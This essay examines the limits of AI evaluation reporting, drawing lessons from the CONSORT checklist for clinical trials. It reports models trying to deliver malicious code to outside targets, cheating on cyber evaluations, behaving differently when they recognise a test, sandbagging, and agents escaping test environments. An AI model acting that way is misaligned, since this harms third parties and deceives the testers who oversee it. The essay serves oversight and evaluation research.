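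A tester who only questioned Mythos 5 would have reached a reassuring but wrong conclusion, however carefully they reported the test. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering that this would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three. These experiments measure how models tend to behave, not what they can do. But a capability test made up of questions has a similar weakness, because good answers don't always predict what happens in practice.

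Models can also score points by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a shortcut hasn't shown that it can carry out the attack, so its score may overstate its ability unless someone reads the record of the run and notices the shortcut.

Testers are sometimes wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 run records and missed some that also had internet access. It did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. Before then, the company could have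 reported in good faith that the test was offline.

### Tests that have become too easy

Once most models score highly on a test, testers can no longer use it to rule out a capability and need a harder one. AISI has been building progressively harder cyber evaluations since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

By spring 2026 a model could complete both of the institute's simulated networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the results for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These tests can still identify weaker models, but a model that can barely complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" would get the same score as one capable of a far harder attack.

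As tests become less able to rule out a capability, developers rely more on judgement and on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Three weeks later, it placed Claude Opus 5.5 below the same threshold, partly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of that model's weaknesses. The comparison is sensible, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it was probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

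### Models that recognise a test

After the July incident, AISI wanted to know whether other models would behave the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
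|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
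| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros probably don't mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because the model reached its memory limit early in 153 of 200 runs.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within its limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of the runs analysed for this. AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

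Attack rates alone can't show whether a later model is safer or only suspects tests more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, it will attack in about 59% of all runs. A later model with the same tendencies that suspects a test in 95% of runs will attack in 3%. The measured rate falls by 56 points, although the later model would be just as dangerous whenever it didn't suspect a test.

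The models' stated reasons don't settle the question either, because a well-trained model and a badly trained one that could predict what the tester wanted to hear would both describe the attack as harmful and out of scope. Both explanations could be partly right. AISI lacks details of Anthropic's training that might help distinguish them, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in crediting that training. AISI is sharing the run records with METR for an independent review.

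If the 300 runs of Opus 5.5 are independent, zero attacks is compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 1.3% in simulations like these. More runs wouldn't help much, because the rate could still be much higher in situations that the model treats as real.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. But testers can't dismiss bad behaviour for this reason, because models sometimes mistake real situations for simulations, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model believes the situation is simulated.

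A developer can report how often its model recognises tests without telling readers how much this affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives a figure of 43% for transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, and Anthropic could partly answer it by running the same scenarios with and without clues that they are tests and publishing both results.

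Clues that a model is being tested are harder to remove. AISI has built software that imitates the working environment of a coding assistant inside an AI company, but more capable models may notice details that the software's designers missed. Capability tests face the same problem if a model deliberately does badly, which is known as sandbagging. A tester who doesn't detect sandbagging will report the low score accurately but draw the wrong conclusion about what the model can do.

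### Abilities that appear after the test

A test result is out of date once someone finds a better way to use the model, and a larger computing budget can make an important difference. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes a chart of progress on The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Older models stop making progress early, but the newest ones improve steeply after the first million. A tester with a limit of one million tokens could report that limit clearly and still badly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. AISI has also found that raising the limit changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving, so forecasts based on capped tests could be wrong.

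The model may also change. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and the newer version in six of ten. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, so these attempts alone don't show an improvement. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of one. Readers of the original results would have had an outdated picture within about a month, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

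Later training is a further risk for open-weight models. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that the safeguard might not survive fine-tuning. A developer's tests could correctly show that a model lacked a dangerous ability at release, and a user could then restore it by fine-tuning. STREAM requires a forecast, so readers at least know to expect such changes, though nobody can forecast a technique that doesn't exist yet.

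### Objections to reporting standards

Given these limits, some critics doubt that a detailed standard is worth the trouble, partly because they worry that developers will tune their models to the tests they have to report. Developers could train a model to score well on a test of useful skills, or to refuse the questions in a test of dangerous ones. But a developer already knows which tests it runs, so describing them doesn't give it any new opportunity to do this. The description helps outsiders write similar questions and check whether the model performs similarly on them. The objection is stronger against a law that names particular tests and sets a passing score, but STREAM does neither.

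Disclosing problems may also put a company at a disadvantage. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments, the European Commission sent both companies questions. A company that had kept quiet about a similar escape might have avoided them. Requiring the same disclosures from every company reduces this disadvantage, and regulators can treat self-reported problems more leniently than hidden ones. A common standard also makes it fairer to be suspicious of gaps, because a careful developer can see what to include and avoid suspicion by writing a few more sentences. These measures only work if someone has the power to find out what a silent company left out.

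Cost is a more serious problem for small evaluators, which may have only a handful of staff. Much of what STREAM requires, such as the number of runs and the model version, costs almost nothing to report because the tester already knows it. A human baseline is expensive, but STREAM doesn't require one. Free software can reduce other costs. AISI's optstop ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and its Transect helps people follow what an agent did in a long run. A small evaluator that still can't manage a full report could start with ISED's five minimum disclosures. Large developers can afford more, so cost shouldn't excuse them from full reporting.

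A fixed standard will also become outdated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that most models claimed in under 10% of runs that their tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a few months later. A standard written before Astra would have had little reason to require developers to report this rate. Revising the standard often would address this, and dating each version would let readers know which one a report follows. The basic reporting requirements change more slowly than the tests, because readers of any benchmark result need to know the number of questions and the model version.

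The remaining objection is that a developer can complete every item in a reporting standard with vague or selective answers, and busy officials may take the completed form as a sign of quality. It is too early to know how often this happens with AI reporting standards, but medicine has had a reporting standard since 1996.

### What happened in medicine

CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is a checklist for reporting randomised clinical trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review examined whether trials were reported more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT. It combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and used 27 measures of completeness, most of them single checklist items.

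Endorsing journals did better than other journals on 25 of the 27 measures, and five of these differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The largest significant difference on a single item was in allocation concealment, which means hiding the next patient's treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30% of trials in other journals did so, about 54% in endorsing journals would. Trials in endorsing journals did not describe the treatments themselves any better.

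The evidence that endorsement causes better reporting is fairly weak. None of the 50 evaluations randomly assigned journals to endorse CONSORT, and journals with stricter editors may be more likely to endorse it. Three of the review's authors also led the development of CONSORT. But endorsement often meant only a recommendation in the instructions to authors, so the review may offer little evidence of what firm enforcement could achieve. Turner and colleagues concluded that reporting remained inadequate despite the apparent benefit.

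Researchers can describe their methods adequately and still be dishonest in choosing which results to report. They are supposed to state before a trial which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or days in hospital, and then report those outcomes. Switching outcomes matters because a trial of a useless drug with 12 independent outcomes has a 46% chance of at least one statistically significant result (1 − 0.95¹²).

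In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked for outcome switching in every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT. The team compared each trial's published outcomes with those in the earlier protocol or public registry, and accepted any change that the researchers had declared. It then sent the journal a correction letter for each misreported trial.

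| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Trials needing a correction | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 58 (87%) | 23 (40%) |

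Researchers correctly reported only 55% of their planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on main outcomes, but it still needed 20 corrections and published none of the letters requesting them. Some editors defended practices that conflict with CONSORT. Editors at *Annals*, for instance, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results.

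COMPare shows that prestigious journals can publicly endorse a reporting standard and still let most of their authors break it. It can't show that CONSORT made no difference, because it covered few trials at some journals and had no comparison group of journals that didn't endorse the standard. Together with the Cochrane review, COMPare suggests that a checklist can improve descriptions of methods while selective reporting remains common.

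### Which lessons carry over to AI

Without checks, a developer's promise to follow STREAM would be about as reliable as a journal's endorsement of CONSORT. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, even though they looked only at outcomes. At that pace, one person would need about one to nine working weeks to check a system card with 50 tests. Regulators could reduce the work by checking a random sample of tests, as long as developers didn't know in advance which tests were in it.

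Anyone checking an evaluation report also needs an earlier plan to compare it with. Goldacre and colleagues could detect switched outcomes in clinical trials because researchers had registered the trials. AI developers rarely publish a comparable plan, so pre-registration would do more against selective reporting than a longer checklist. Journals rejected some of the letters that Goldacre and colleagues sent to correct the trial reports. An AI developer that controls its own model report can also decide not to publish a correction, so someone else, such as a regulator, should keep a public record of disputed results.

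The comparison is weaker in other respects. A journal can refuse to publish a poor report, but AI developers publish their own, so pressure to improve has to come from regulators, customers or outside evaluators. Trial protocols are usually safe to publish, unlike some plans for testing weapons knowledge. CONSORT's developers revised it in 2001 and 2010, a pace that would be far too slow for AI. A drug stays the same after its trial, while a developer can update a model within weeks. Medical researchers can often use a dummy treatment to stop patients from knowing whether they got the real one, but AI testers have no equally reliable way to stop a model from recognising a test.

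Repeating a clinical trial can take years and needs new patients, but an outsider with access to the same model and questions can often rerun an AI benchmark in days. A regulator that doubts a developer's score can ask for that access and check the score directly, instead of debating the quality of the developer's report.
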